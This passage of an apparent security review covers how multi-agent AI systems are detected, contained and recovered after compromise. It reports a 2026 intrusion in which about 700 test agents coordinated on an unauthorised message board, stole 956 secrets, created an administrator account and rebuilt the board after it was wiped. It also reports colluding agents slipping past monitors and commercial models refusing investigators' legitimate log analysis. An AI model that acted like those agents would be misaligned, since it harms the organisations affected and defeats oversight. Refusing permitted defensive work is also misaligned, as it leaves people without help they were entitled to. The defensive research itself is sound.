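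OpenAI was slower to recognise its own part. It learned of the breach from Hugging Face's public disclosure and made contact on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. It connected the breach to its agents on 20 July, nine days after the first Hugging Face data was exposed. On 19 July, more than five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempt to stop the tests. In that time the agents read the 956 secrets, took control of the internal server and created an administrator account.

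Detection also depended on which channels the monitors could see. The roughly 700 agents in the attack coordinated through the unauthorised message board that METR investigated, and InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that together they pursued goals none could have achieved alone. A graph of the permitted channels would have shown no links between the agents, so a detector like G-Safeguard would have had no edges to analyse.

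OpenAI says that its current monitoring, which reads the models' written reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, since a monitor that reads reasoning can recognise a plan before the agent carries it out. But the company made the estimate afterwards, when it knew what to look for, and agents may not always reveal their plans in writing. The June alert also shows that people can receive a warning well in advance and decide to do nothing. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause a test if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

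### Models as investigators

Hugging Face found the intrusion with a detection system that uses a language model to separate real threats from everyday noise in security signals. Hugging Face says that correlating these signals exposed the breach. This is consistent with noze's criticism if the correlation came after the agents had already spread.

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), quoted at length in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 recovered actions by the agents over four and a half days, including the preparations outside Hugging Face. Most of these actions failed. Each failure could have triggered an alert, but the thousands of failures also hid the few successful steps. A person who spent one minute on each action would need about 37 working days to review them all.

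Hugging Face instead gave the log to analysis agents, which rebuilt the timeline, listed the stolen credentials and separated real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours rather than days. Much of the attackers' traffic was encoded, and noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the exposed secrets that decoding recovered. Replacing only the credentials found by the simple search would have left most of the stolen ones usable.

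The investigators first tried commercial models, which according to noze included Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The analysis required sending these models real attack commands, and their safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model with openly available weights, and ran it on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face does not say how long the refusals delayed the analysis, but it recommends that defenders choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

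## What can containment and recovery still save?

By the time a monitor flags an agent, other agents may already have read its output. If only the flagged agent is stopped, the others can still act on what they read, but stopping the whole system also destroys work the attack never touched. Suppose the kitchen company learns on Tuesday that its mail agent saved a false account number on Monday. Cutting off the mail agent won't remove the number from the shared memory or cancel a payment the orchestrator has already planned. Shutting down all four agents would stop the payment, along with every genuine order.

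*AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more selective response. The system records what each agent reads and, after an alert, uses this record to stop only the work that the bad data has reached.

### Tracing the bad data

Airlock runs a supervising program on every computer in the system. Agents hold no device credentials, so they must use this program to send messages, open shared files or act on the outside world. The program logs each step, and a central controller combines the logs into a graph showing which agents and files influenced which others. The graph also links successive turns of a conversation, because an agent's memory carries information from one to the next.

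When an alert names a faulty item, the controller traces its influence forward. It marks something as tainted if the alert named it, or if it used something that was already tainted. An agent v that read a tainted item u therefore becomes tainted only if

t_taint(u) ≤ t_use(u → v),

where t_taint(u) is when u became tainted and t_use(u → v) is when v used it. This spares an agent that read a file before the error got into it. Like FIDES, Airlock assumes that an agent used everything it received, unless the agent declares otherwise.

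Airlock then has two ways to respond. Its default, full quarantine, pauses every tainted agent and holds every tainted file and pending action.

The other is a minimum cut, which tries to interrupt less work. The operators first decide which actions need protection, such as payments. The controller draws a second graph, containing only work in progress and what each agent could do next. It then looks for the cheapest set of switches that leaves no path from tainted work to a protected action. A switch might pause a task, hold back a message or withdraw a permission, and its cost is an estimate of the sound work it would interrupt. If C is the chosen set and c(a) the cost of switch a, the controller minimises

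Σ c(a) over all a in C.

It counts a switch as blocking an action only if the switch can take effect first:

t_now + β + L < d.

Here β is an allowance for planning (50 milliseconds), L is the time a command needs to reach the switch (400 milliseconds by default), and d is the earliest time the action could happen. A switch that needs 450 milliseconds doesn't count as a way to stop an action that could happen in 300 milliseconds. These estimates can be wrong, so Airlock can also place temporary holds, which it releases only after every computer involved has confirmed that the cut is in force.

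At the kitchen company, full quarantine would pause the orchestrator if it had read the false account number. The minimum cut might withdraw only the payments agent's access to the bank, so the orchestrator could still answer questions about stock.

### A wrong schedule in a smart home

In one test, a planning agent gives a household assistant a device schedule with a corrupted entry. The assistant answers questions and operates a desk lamp. A separate automation agent operates two other devices and never reads the schedule.

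In the late-alert version, the alert arrives 15 seconds after the assistant starts work. By then, 15 of the 81 tasks are tainted and the assistant has carried out seven wrong lamp commands. Another 13 will follow if nothing stops them, starting 7.6 seconds after the alert. The table shows what happened after the alert, averaged over five runs.

| Response | Wrong lamp commands | Wrong answers | Automation commands completed |
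|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Block the faulty schedule | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Cut the planner's outgoing links (G-Safeguard) | 11 | 33 | 10 |
| Stop the planner's team | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Block all device commands | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Airlock, minimum cut | 0 | 32.6 | 10 |

Blocking the schedule came too late because the assistant already had it in memory. Both versions of Airlock stopped all 13 commands without disturbing the automation agent.

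Stopping the planner's team worked as well as full quarantine in this case. The minimum cut kept the assistant available, but this was of little use because none of its answers was correct. The operators had classified answers as not needing protection.

When the alert came before the assistant had read the schedule, the simplest response, blocking the schedule, worked best and kept all 45 answers correct. Each version of Airlock averaged only nine correct answers because its hold usually arrived after the assistant had read the bad entry.

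### Wider results

Zhan and colleagues compared the same kinds of response in 54 runs of larger workflows, using scripted agents instead of language models. A run counted as clean if no tainted agent took a protected action after the alert. The last column leaves out work the system had to repeat.

| Response | Clean runs, of 54 | Sound work kept (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Block the source's output | 3 | 100% |
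| Cut the source's outgoing links (G-Safeguard) | 12 | 100% |
| Stop the source's team | 15 | 99% |
| Stop every task downstream of the source | 54 | 38% |
| Block all protected actions | 54 | 65% |
| Trace, then hold tainted files and actions | 54 | 94% |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 54 | 83% |
| Airlock, minimum cut | 54 | 100% |

Most of the benefit seems to come from the tracing. A simpler version, which held tainted files and actions without pausing any agents, was just as clean and kept more work than full quarantine. The minimum cut kept 4.3 percentage points more work than quarantine in matched runs, a difference that could be chance. Its advantage was clear only when the faulty agents kept starting new tasks. In that case, it kept all the sound work, compared with 54% for quarantine.

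The controls built into existing software did worse than Airlock, which gave a clean result in all 42 runs. With A2A, cancelling the faulty agent gave a clean result in 12 of 42 runs, while cancelling everything always gave a clean result but kept no work.

The group also ran 161 trials with real lamps and language models, in which a corrupted calendar booking misled agents that were preparing meeting rooms. The model that read the booking accepted it as correct in every faulty run. After the alert, Gemma 4 and three commercial models carried out 75 wrong actions in 20 runs without containment, while no model carried out any with Airlock. When the error entered through the main planner, quarantine stopped the building's assistant from answering, but with the minimum cut it still answered five of six questions correctly. The cut was more useful here than in the first smart home because only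 one of the questions concerned the corrupted booking.

### What Airlock takes for granted

These comparisons start with an alert that correctly names the source, so they do not test detection. In another 36 runs, the alert named only a later symptom, and Airlock treated that symptom as the source. Nine of these runs failed, all in a workflow where the fault had also spread along other branches.

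Airlock also assumes that agents don't adapt to evade it. An attacker who knew how it worked could try to contaminate a widely read file, so that quarantine would shut down as much of the company as possible.

All traffic must also pass through the supervising programs, and running agents in nominally separate environments doesn't guarantee this. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) started two such environments with the default settings of a common coding-agent tool and passed three test messages from one to the other over a shared network. Turning off the receiver's network access blocked this route.

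Airlock also had trouble with large systems. In a stress test with 63 agents, only one of 22 runs was clean, because logs often reached the controller about a minute late and harmful actions happened before then. The controller never wrongly reported that it had contained the fault. A simulation had predicted that every paired run on 32 sites would be clean, but none of the ten runs on real computers was. Airlock's good results in simulation may therefore not carry over to large systems.

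### Stop commands that leave work running

Many companies have only the stop controls that come with their agent software. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested these controls in six popular frameworks, including LangGraph, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK. None of the frameworks reliably prevented further actions after a pause, cancellation or timeout.

In the most common failure, the software paused an action for approval but still ran others the agent had planned in the same step. For example, it might hold an order for a manager's approval but pay the deposit while the manager is still deciding, so a rejection comes too late. This happened in all five frameworks that can ask for approval before an action. Khan also found tools that finished their work after the software had reported a cancellation or timeout.

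In tests with real models, 215 of 1,200 runs let an action through during a pause, including every run in which the model planned the two actions side by side. The flaw didn't appear on ordinary customer-service tasks because the models made changes one at a time, but an attacker could use prompt injection to make a model plan actions side by side. Khan's remedy is a separate gate that every action must pass. It blocked all the failures in the tests but, like Airlock, it works only if nothing can bypass it.

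Stopping an agent may also leave its sub-agents running. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes supervisors that hand tasks to sub-agents and then shut down, while the sub-agents continue unsupervised. If the kitchen company's orchestrator had created a temporary agent to chase late orders, that agent might keep emailing suppliers after the orchestrator was stopped.

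Reid and colleagues recommend three controls:

- An orchestrator that shuts down should signal its sub-agents to shut down too.
- Every agent should have a time limit, so that it stops even if the signal never arrives.
- The platform should cap the number of sub-agents and what they can use, which limits the damage from any that remain.

Somebody must also have the right to stop each agent. *When Child Inherits* (2026) sets out a default in which only an agent's direct parent or the main agent may stop it. It also analyses a system that broke this rule and let a sub-agent stop its sibling. An attacker who controlled one sub-agent in such a system might be able to shut down another that was meant to check the first one's work.

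Agents' earlier instructions can still take effect after every agent has stopped. If the payments agent scheduled a transfer for Friday before it stopped, the bank will still make it. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) lists other things that can outlive an agent, including queued jobs, credentials derived from the original one, and messages that another company has already accepted. It proposes a certificate that accounts for every item that relied on a cancelled permission, but only if the item was registered. Each registered item must have ended, have taken effect before the cancellation, or have a separate valid permission.

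### Why containment is not recovery

Yang and colleagues point out that stopping harmful information from spreading doesn't restore a system once copies exist elsewhere. In the smart home, Airlock protected the lamp after the late alert, but the assistant still had the wrong schedule in memory and would have kept giving wrong answers.

Shared files can make an error persist even when people try to correct it. Reid and colleagues describe a 2025 incident, not caused by an attack, in which four agents were organising an event. OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. Another agent, Claude Sonnet, couldn't find the list and created an empty file with the list's name, which the agents then treated as proof that the list existed. They searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

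The agents behind the Hugging Face intrusion also show that a problem can return after a clean-up. According to Zhan and colleagues, newly started agents soon built a message board to replace the one OpenAI had wiped.

### The steps of recovery

Yang and colleagues name four tasks, to which *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* adds a preliminary one. For the false account number, they would look like this:

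1. **Preserve the evidence.** The company isolates the false note and records what is linked to it before deleting anything, since deletion could destroy the trail to other copies.
2. **Find the descendants.** It looks for every summary, plan, file, credential and agent that came from the note.
3. **Revoke authority.** It cancels the pending payment and any permissions that agents received because of the note.
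4. **Repair the state.** It removes the false number, restores the real one and redoes work that relied on the wrong one.
5. **Verify.** It runs a test payment task and checks which account the agents choose. Checking only that the note is gone could miss a copy under another name.

The second step limits all the later ones, because a company can repair only the descendants it finds. Finding them is much easier if the software recorded what each agent read, as Airlock does.

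Tracing can also get in the way of repairs. In a trial with three coding assistants, Airlock marked an assistant as tainted whenever it opened a tainted document, even to fix it. The controller had to recalculate its response 23 times during the repair. Zhan and colleagues suggest letting a person declare a repaired document clean.

### How well does repair work?

Few researchers have measured what containment and recovery can save. Across 197 works, Yang and colleagues found that recovery is tested less directly than prevention or containment. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll back a change.

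Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide one of the few measurements of recovery in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*. They gave an agent faulty memories in 150 shopping, travel and customer-support tasks, let it produce a wrong result, and then told the repair software which memories were at fault. The software deleted those memories and followed recorded links from them to later conclusions. It kept the conclusions that had independent support, set aside the rest, and repeated only the steps needed for a new answer.

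This repair method gave a correct answer in 85.3% of cases, compared with 77.3% for the best alternative, in which a language model judged what to repair. It also used 41.8% fewer model calls. But when the agents used the repaired memory again, the fault came back at a rate of 26.6%, versus 12.1% for the alternative.

The second result may matter more than the first. The recurrence rates appear to be shares of the cases each method had fixed, since they match 34 of 128 for the targeted method and 14 of 116 for the alternative. If so, the targeted method fixed more cases at first, but slightly fewer stayed fixed, 94 of 150 compared with 102 for the alternative.

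Its lenient rules may be part of the reason. The software keeps a conclusion if at least one of its sources is clean, even if that source supports only half of it. It also sets aside a derived memory only if that memory repeats a specific detail from the faulty one, such as a number or date. The software would probably catch a copy of the false account number, but it could miss a note saying that the supplier's new bank details are reliable.

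These tests involved a single agent. *PropGuard* (2026) extends the idea to several agents. It repairs the agent where the contamination entered, then has the agents downstream redo their work from its corrected answer.

### Resuming an interrupted job

After containment, someone usually has to finish the work that the attack interrupted. Wu and colleagues' experiments suggest that a fresh agent can complete the attack if it is given the saved history and told to continue.

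The researchers built 20 scenarios, including refunds, medical data and software releases. In each, a model with weakened safeguards worked towards a harmful goal until it was about to take the harmful action. The researchers froze the history at that point, gave it to another model and told it to continue. For comparison, they gave each model a normal task, and also asked it openly to take the same harmful action. The table shows how often the model took the harmful action.

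| Model | Normal task | Open request | Inherited history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

The two GLM models refused most open requests but often finished a harmful job that seemed to be under way. Each scenario was run only once, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

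The study doesn't measure a recovery rate, because a run without harm isn't necessarily a recovery. When DeepSeek received only part of the history, it caused no harm in any of its 60 runs, but it also completed no task safely. It ran out of time in 22 runs and left the other 38 unresolved. GLM-5.3-flash caused harm in six such runs and completed the task safely in 14. Counting only harm would make DeepSeek look better at recovery.

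Wu and colleagues recommend isolating or resetting affected agents and checking authorisation again when work resumes, but haven't tested these measures. The kitchen company would be safer restarting from the office manager's original request than from the agents' saved conversation.

### What nobody can undo

Some harm is permanent. Khan defines an action as taking effect once the tool can no longer take it back, such as when an email leaves for delivery. After that, the company can at best compensate for the harm, and often needs someone else's cooperation.

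| Harm | Can the company reverse it? | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| False account number in the notes | Yes, if it finds every copy | Delete the copies and redo the affected work |
| Stolen bank credential | It can't get the secret back, but can make it useless | Replace the credential and check how the thief used it |
| Completed payment | Not on its own | Ask the bank to recover the money |
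| Leaked salaries | No | Tell the people affected and prevent further leaks |

Careless recovery can cause new harm. When software returns an agent to an earlier state, the agent may repeat a request in slightly different words, and the receiving system may treat it as new. *Always-On Agents* warns that this can send a payment twice or restore a revoked permission. In Zhan and colleagues' tests, LangGraph's rollback stopped the bad data every time but repeated 25 actions in the outside world.

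A lost connection creates a similar risk. If the payments agent sends an order and gets no reply, the bank may or may not have paid. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) contrasts blindly resending the order, which can produce a second payment, with treating the result as unknown until the bank's records show whether the payment went through.

Some designs instead delay the moment when an action becomes permanent. Cordon, a system described in the same paper, queues outgoing actions and checks them together before releasing any. If the kitchen company held its payments until the evening, it could still stop one after an alert in the afternoon. It could also hold emails containing salaries, although staff would wait longer for legitimate ones.

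## Which does better, prevention or detection?

Prevention does better when the harm can't be undone, because an alarm raised after salaries have leaked can't make them secret again. Detection can be the better choice when prevention misses most attacks and someone can step in before most of the damage is done. Few experiments test both on the same system, and several that seem to do so compare defences that all act before the harm.

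### What each side recommends

Liu and colleagues want a multi-model system to validate every data request, tool call and message between models before it takes effect. They contrast this with perimeter defences, which they say respond only after a breach.

Designers of rule-based systems such as CaMeL and FIDES want guarantees. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains their reasoning. Once an agent can move money or delete records, prompt injection becomes an authorisation problem, and security depends on whether the software permits the action, however persuasive the malicious text was. But the same paper notes that researchers have tested these systems against fixed sets of attacks. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to break most of the filters they tried, and the rule-based systems had not yet been tested this way.

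Security agencies plan for prevention to fail. David C, of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, advises developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of prompt injection, and to beware of any product that claims to stop it. He puts limits on the system's actions, enforced by ordinary software, ahead of attempts to keep malicious text away from the model. Monitoring is also worthwhile because attackers usually have to refine their wording, so a series of failed tool calls may reveal an attack early. If a company can't tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests that a language model may be unsuitable.

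The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend least privilege and overlapping layers of defence. They also advise companies to rehearse how they would detect, contain and recover from a compromised agent, and to be able to return an agent to a known good state. They close by advising companies to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency, as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive.

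The agencies also caution against relying on detection because when an attacker misuses a trusted agent, the logs look legitimate, which delays the alarm.

### Zero trust includes detection

Zero trust assumes that an attacker may already be inside, so it needs detection. Liu and colleagues say that breaches are inevitable, and their proposed design monitors its models and isolates any that seem compromised. They also warn that if a company verifies identities without monitoring, attackers who get in can stay. SagaLLM, one of the systems they include, provides recovery by pairing each agent with another that reverses its faulty operations.

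Many of the perimeter defences they criticise, including access control and output filtering, can act before any harm occurs. They report that one output filter, Self-Defense, cut attack success to almost zero. They also say the output checks in their own zero-trust design resemble perimeter security.

Researchers don't apply the labels "proactive" and "reactive" consistently. Liu and colleagues list G-Safeguard, a detector that cuts a suspicious agent's outgoing links, as proactive, whereas Shi and colleagues call it reactive. "Reactive" fits its timing better, because it acts after an agent looks suspicious.

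Other researchers use "detection" for something that happens before the task starts. *Aligning Tool Descriptions and Implementations to Detect Prompt Injections in LLM Agents* (2026) follows a common division of defences into prevention, which neutralises a malicious instruction so that the model carries on with the user's task, and detection, which recognises the instruction and blocks or cleans the input. Both count as prevention under the definitions used here, so a paper in which "detection" beats "prevention" may contain no evidence about catching an attack after a breach.

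Liu and colleagues' claim about where the checks should be has better support. Yang and colleagues note that an input can be safe when it enters a system and become harmful later, as it gains reach or authority. This supports putting checks inside the system, and some of those checks will have to detect breaches.

### Four defences on six agents

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) tested several kinds of defence on one multi-model system. Its six agents analysed financial documents. One was an orchestrator, and the other five retrieved filings, ran calculations, analysed the results, checked them against regulations and wrote the output.

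Paul and Nandy tried 14 routes of attack, with 50 malicious texts for each. Three routes used the user's input, four used tool outputs such as planted documents, and four used messages between agents. The other three manipulated the orchestrator, for example by making it send a compliance task to an agent with no compliance rules. An attack succeeded if the target agent acted outside its permitted scope. The researchers ran every attack on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and reported the highest of the three success rates.

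They compared four defences with a system that had only warnings in its agents' prompts:

- Signed messages carry a record of who contributed to them, and agents set aside any message without a valid signature.
- Boundary cleaning checks the format and length of everything that enters or leaves an agent, and uses a classifier to look for instructions.
- Role-based tool limits stop an agent from calling tools that its job doesn't need.
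- Anomaly detection compares the flow of messages with the expected pattern.

| Defence | User input | Tool outputs | Messages between agents | Orchestrator | Mean of the 14 routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% | 31.2% |
| Signed messages | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% | 21.0% |
| Boundary cleaning | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% | 18.1% |
| Role-based tool limits | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% | 26.1% |
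| Anomaly detection | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% | 21.7% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |

The last column weights each category by its number of routes. Paul and Nandy give 4.2% for all four defences together, which doesn't match their category figures. Several of their rates, including the 4.5%, don't correspond to a whole number of successes in 150 or 200 attempts. The combination clearly beat any single defence, but the exact figures may be unreliable.

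Each defence does best against the attacks it was designed for, so the averages in the last column depend on the mix of routes. Cleaning comes first and tool limits last with this mix, but with twice as many routes through messages between agents, signing would have come first, at 17.0%, and cleaning second, at 21.0%.

The average also gives every successful attack equal weight. Role-based limits rank last by that average, yet they stopped every observed attempt to gain extra privileges because the software refused any call outside the agent's role. A company whose main worry is a forbidden payment might reasonably choose them first.

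Paul and Nandy say that anomaly detection caught 84% of cascading attempts, meaning attacks through the orchestrator. This figure is the relative fall in successful attacks, from 28% to 4.5%, and they don't separately report how many attacks the detector flagged or how quickly. It is also unclear whether the detector acts before messages are delivered. Their paper describes a monitor that runs asynchronously and can only read messages, but their slides describe it as flagging deviations before they reach the orchestrator. If the monitor holds messages until it has judged them, it is prevention. If it only reads them, something else must have stopped the attacks, and the result depends on how fast that happened.

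The new defences also faced an easier test than the warnings did. When a malicious text failed against the warnings, the researchers revised it until it was more likely to work. They didn't revise the texts to defeat signing, cleaning or the detector, and they acknowledge that an attacker who adapted to these defences might do better. Signing in particular may help less than the table suggests, since an honest agent can sign a message that contains a stranger's demand.

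### Other tests on one system

*ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for running different attacks and defences on the same multi-model systems. It tests four defences. The first is a security prompt that warns the agents. The second is a monitor, a separate language model that judges each action. The third, a guardian, does the same but remembers earlier actions. In the fourth, dual-LLM, an isolated model summarises tool results so that the working agents never read the raw text.

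| Defence | Harmful requests in a browser | One compromised coding agent | Two colluding coding agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 72% | 30% |
| Security prompt | 7% | 64% | 40% |
| Monitor | 10% | 12% | 30% |
| Guardian | 9% | 12% | 34% |
| Dual-LLM | 9% | 48% | 24% |

These are the attack success rates in a star layout. The columns use different models, so only comparisons within a column are fair.

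In the browser, all four defences worked about equally well. Against a compromised agent that tried to slip vulnerabilities into shared code, the monitor and guardian did far better than the other two. No defence had a measurable effect on collusion, since the differences in the last column could easily be due to chance. Each colluding agent's actions can look harmless on their own, so a monitor that judges one action at a time can easily miss the collusion.

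The monitor is a form of both detection and prevention. It works after an attacker has taken control of an agent, but it can block the agent's actions before they cause harm. Checking actions before they run may be the most useful role for a detector, provided that the software waits for the result.

The comparison is less fair to dual-LLM, which is designed to stop malicious text in documents and tool results from reaching the agents. In this comparison, the attacker's instructions were in the compromised agent from the start. Hagag and colleagues' framework supports indirect prompt injection, but their reported results don't include it. They also used fixed attacks, which probably makes all the defences look better than they would against an attacker who adapts.

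Shi and colleagues compared SAIGuard with defences that isolate agents afterwards. SAIGuard acts earlier, but it also recognises attacks in a different way, so the comparison can't show how much acting early helps. In a test of poisoned memory over several rounds, however, attack success kept rising under the other defences but stayed low with SAIGuard, which fits the idea that timing matters.

A test on single models also suggests that filtering output may not be too late. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports 15,000 attempts to make a model reveal secrets. An output filter alone stopped every leak, while a combination of defences that relied on the model's own judgement let some minor leaks through. The filter's task was presumably easy because its developers knew which secrets to look for. Recognising a wrong bank account in a plausible invoice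 would be much harder.

The same paper shows that short tests can make a defence look more effective than it is. With a defence that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, secrets leaked in 0.4% of cases over 25 rounds and 3.8% over 277 rounds, and the worst leak was far more serious in the longer test.

### A simple model of the loss

Since no experiment settles the matter, a model can at least show what the answer depends on. The numbers here are only an illustration. Suppose that prevention stops a share v of attempts, and that detection catches a share d of the rest in time to limit the damage. If E is the loss when detection succeeds and F the full loss when it fails, the average loss per attempt is

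L = (1 − v) × [d × E + (1 − d) × F].

With E = 20 and F = 100, an extra five percentage points of prevention or detection have these effects:

| Starting point | Loss now | With v raised by 0.05 | With d raised by 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| v = 0.9, d = 0.8 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| v = 0.2, d = 0.8 | 28.8 | 27.0 | 25.6 |

When prevention is already good, the extra step halves the number of attacks that get through. When prevention is poor, most attacks reach the detector, so improving the detector helps more. In general, a small step in prevention saves more than an equal step in detection if

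v > d − E/(F − E).

For d = 0.8, the two are equal at v = 0.55.

Equal steps in percentage points may be a poor comparison, because going from 90% to 95% is often much harder than going from 20% to 25%. Another approach is to compare the effect of halving the share of attacks that each defense misses. Doing this for prevention always halves the loss. Doing it for detection halves the loss only when E is zero, and otherwise reduces it by less, because even the attacks that detection catches cause some damage. From the first starting point, the loss would fall to 1.8 with better prevention and 2.8 with better detection. Improving detection can still be the better investment if it costs less.

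The answer also depends heavily on E. If E equals F, as when an email full of salaries has already gone out, detection saves nothing on that attempt, though it might help the company stop the next one. If the company holds payments until the evening, E for a payment fraud could be close to zero. A company can therefore make detection more valuable, without improving its detector, by delaying actions it can't reverse.

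### What a delay costs

When an instruction copies itself, E grows with every minute before the alarm. Suppose each infected agent infects two others (a reproduction number R of 2) and a generation takes ten minutes. After an hour, or six generations, the latest generation has 64 times as many new infections as the first (2⁶ = 64).

Counting every generation, 3 agents are infected after ten minutes, 15 after half an hour and 127 after an hour. A company with 100 agents would have no clean ones left by then. If each infected agent costs 1 unit to repair, detection after ten minutes limits the loss to 3 out of a possible 100, and detection after an hour saves nothing. OpenAI took more than five hours to act on its alert of 19 July, which would be far too slow here.

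Real outbreaks may grow more slowly, as in the larger runs of *Share-Borne AI Virus*. If new infections appeared at a steady rate, waiting an hour for an alarm instead of ten minutes would mean about six times as many infections, rather than about 40 times.

Prevention that often fails can still give detection more time. If a filter halves the chance that an agent adopts the instruction, R falls from 2 to 1. Each generation then has one new infection on average, and about seven agents are infected after an hour instead of 127. The attack still spreads, but a slower detector can protect agents that would otherwise have been infected by then.

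An automatic response also shortens the delay, since nobody has to read the alert first, but the system will act on false alarms too.

### What defences cost when nobody is attacking

The loss model counts only attacks, but defences also cause losses during ordinary work. Suppose one job in 10,000 is an attack. Raising v from 0.9 to 0.95 reduces the expected loss by 1.8 per attempt, or 0.00018 per job. If the stricter filter wrongly blocks one more genuine job in every thousand, and each mistake loses 1, it adds 0.001 per job, more than five times the reduction. If one job in a hundred is an attack, the same filter reduces the loss from attacks by 0.018 per job, which far outweighs the loss from its mistakes.

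In Hagag and colleagues' coding tests, dual-LLM lowered the share of issues the agents resolved by 9.2 percentage points because the summaries lost useful information, which happens whether or not anyone attacks. The monitor wrongly blocked at least one action in 28% of ordinary tasks, but the agents tried again and completed about as many tasks as without it. Raising the monitor's threshold removed the false alarms but increased the compromised agent's success rate from 12% to 30%.

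Paul and Nandy found that their four defences added only 225 milliseconds of delay in a workflow of about five seconds. But their boundary classifier wrongly flagged 2.3% of what it checked. If that rate applies to each of the workflow's 15 messages, and the mistakes are independent, 29% of harmless jobs would be wrongly flagged at least once. Paul and Nandy didn't measure how many tasks the agents still completed with the defences on.

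Strict data-flow rules can disrupt work more than any of these, as the much lower completion rate with FIDES shows. Detection after the fact interrupts less work, but someone has to check its alerts, most of which will be false if attacks are rare.

### When both layers fail together

Most of this advice ends in a recommendation to use several layers. The benefit depends on the layers failing in different cases, and *SAGE* (2026) warns that those which share training data, base models or infrastructure tend to fail together. The paper gives a limit on what extra layers can achieve. Let γ be the probability of a common cause that defeats every layer at once, and εⱼ the miss rate of layer j otherwise. If the layers are independent apart from the common cause, the probability that an attack passes all of them is

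γ + (1 − γ) × ε₁ × ε₂ × … × εₙ.

Three fully independent layers that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 0.1%. If a common cause lets 2% of attacks past every layer (γ = 2%), the three layers together miss about 2.1%, and a fourth layer lowers that only to 2.01%. To get below 2%, the company has to remove the common cause.

One such cause is using the same model for the agents, the message filter and the monitor. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) makes a similar argument about software, where a model tends to overlook the same flaws it tends to create. The paper also cites evidence that as models become more capable, their errors become more alike.

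This changes the loss model, because d should be measured only on attacks that got past prevention. A detector might catch 80% of all attacks but only 40% of those that got past the filter. With v = 0.9, the average loss is then 6.8 instead of 3.6, a difference that testing each layer separately would not reveal.

A second model from another company may still make the same errors as the first. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) found that models from different vendors share errors when they judge agents' actions. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) suggests that a shared design isn't always the reason. In its jailbreak tests, the two safeguards with the most similar failures were detectors reading the same network. Their failures had a correlation of 0.646, only 0.026 above what the paper's comparison model predicted without a shared mechanism. Some attacks may be hard for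 every safeguard to stop, in which case replacing one detector with another would help less than expected.

The kitchen company's list of registered bank accounts and a language model fail for different reasons. The list fails, for example, when an employee registers the wrong account. Combining the list with a monitor that looks for inflated amounts would therefore give the company two layers that are less likely to fail together.

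Two layers can also fail together if an attacker controls both. *Towards Unifying Quantitative Security Benchmarking for Multi Agent Systems* (2025) describes an agent that checks another agent's output. If an attacker compromises both agents, the checker approves the harmful action, and anyone relying on its approval is worse informed than with no check. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping agents in isolated environments where they can't write to the logs, so that a compromised agent can't erase the evidence a detector needs.
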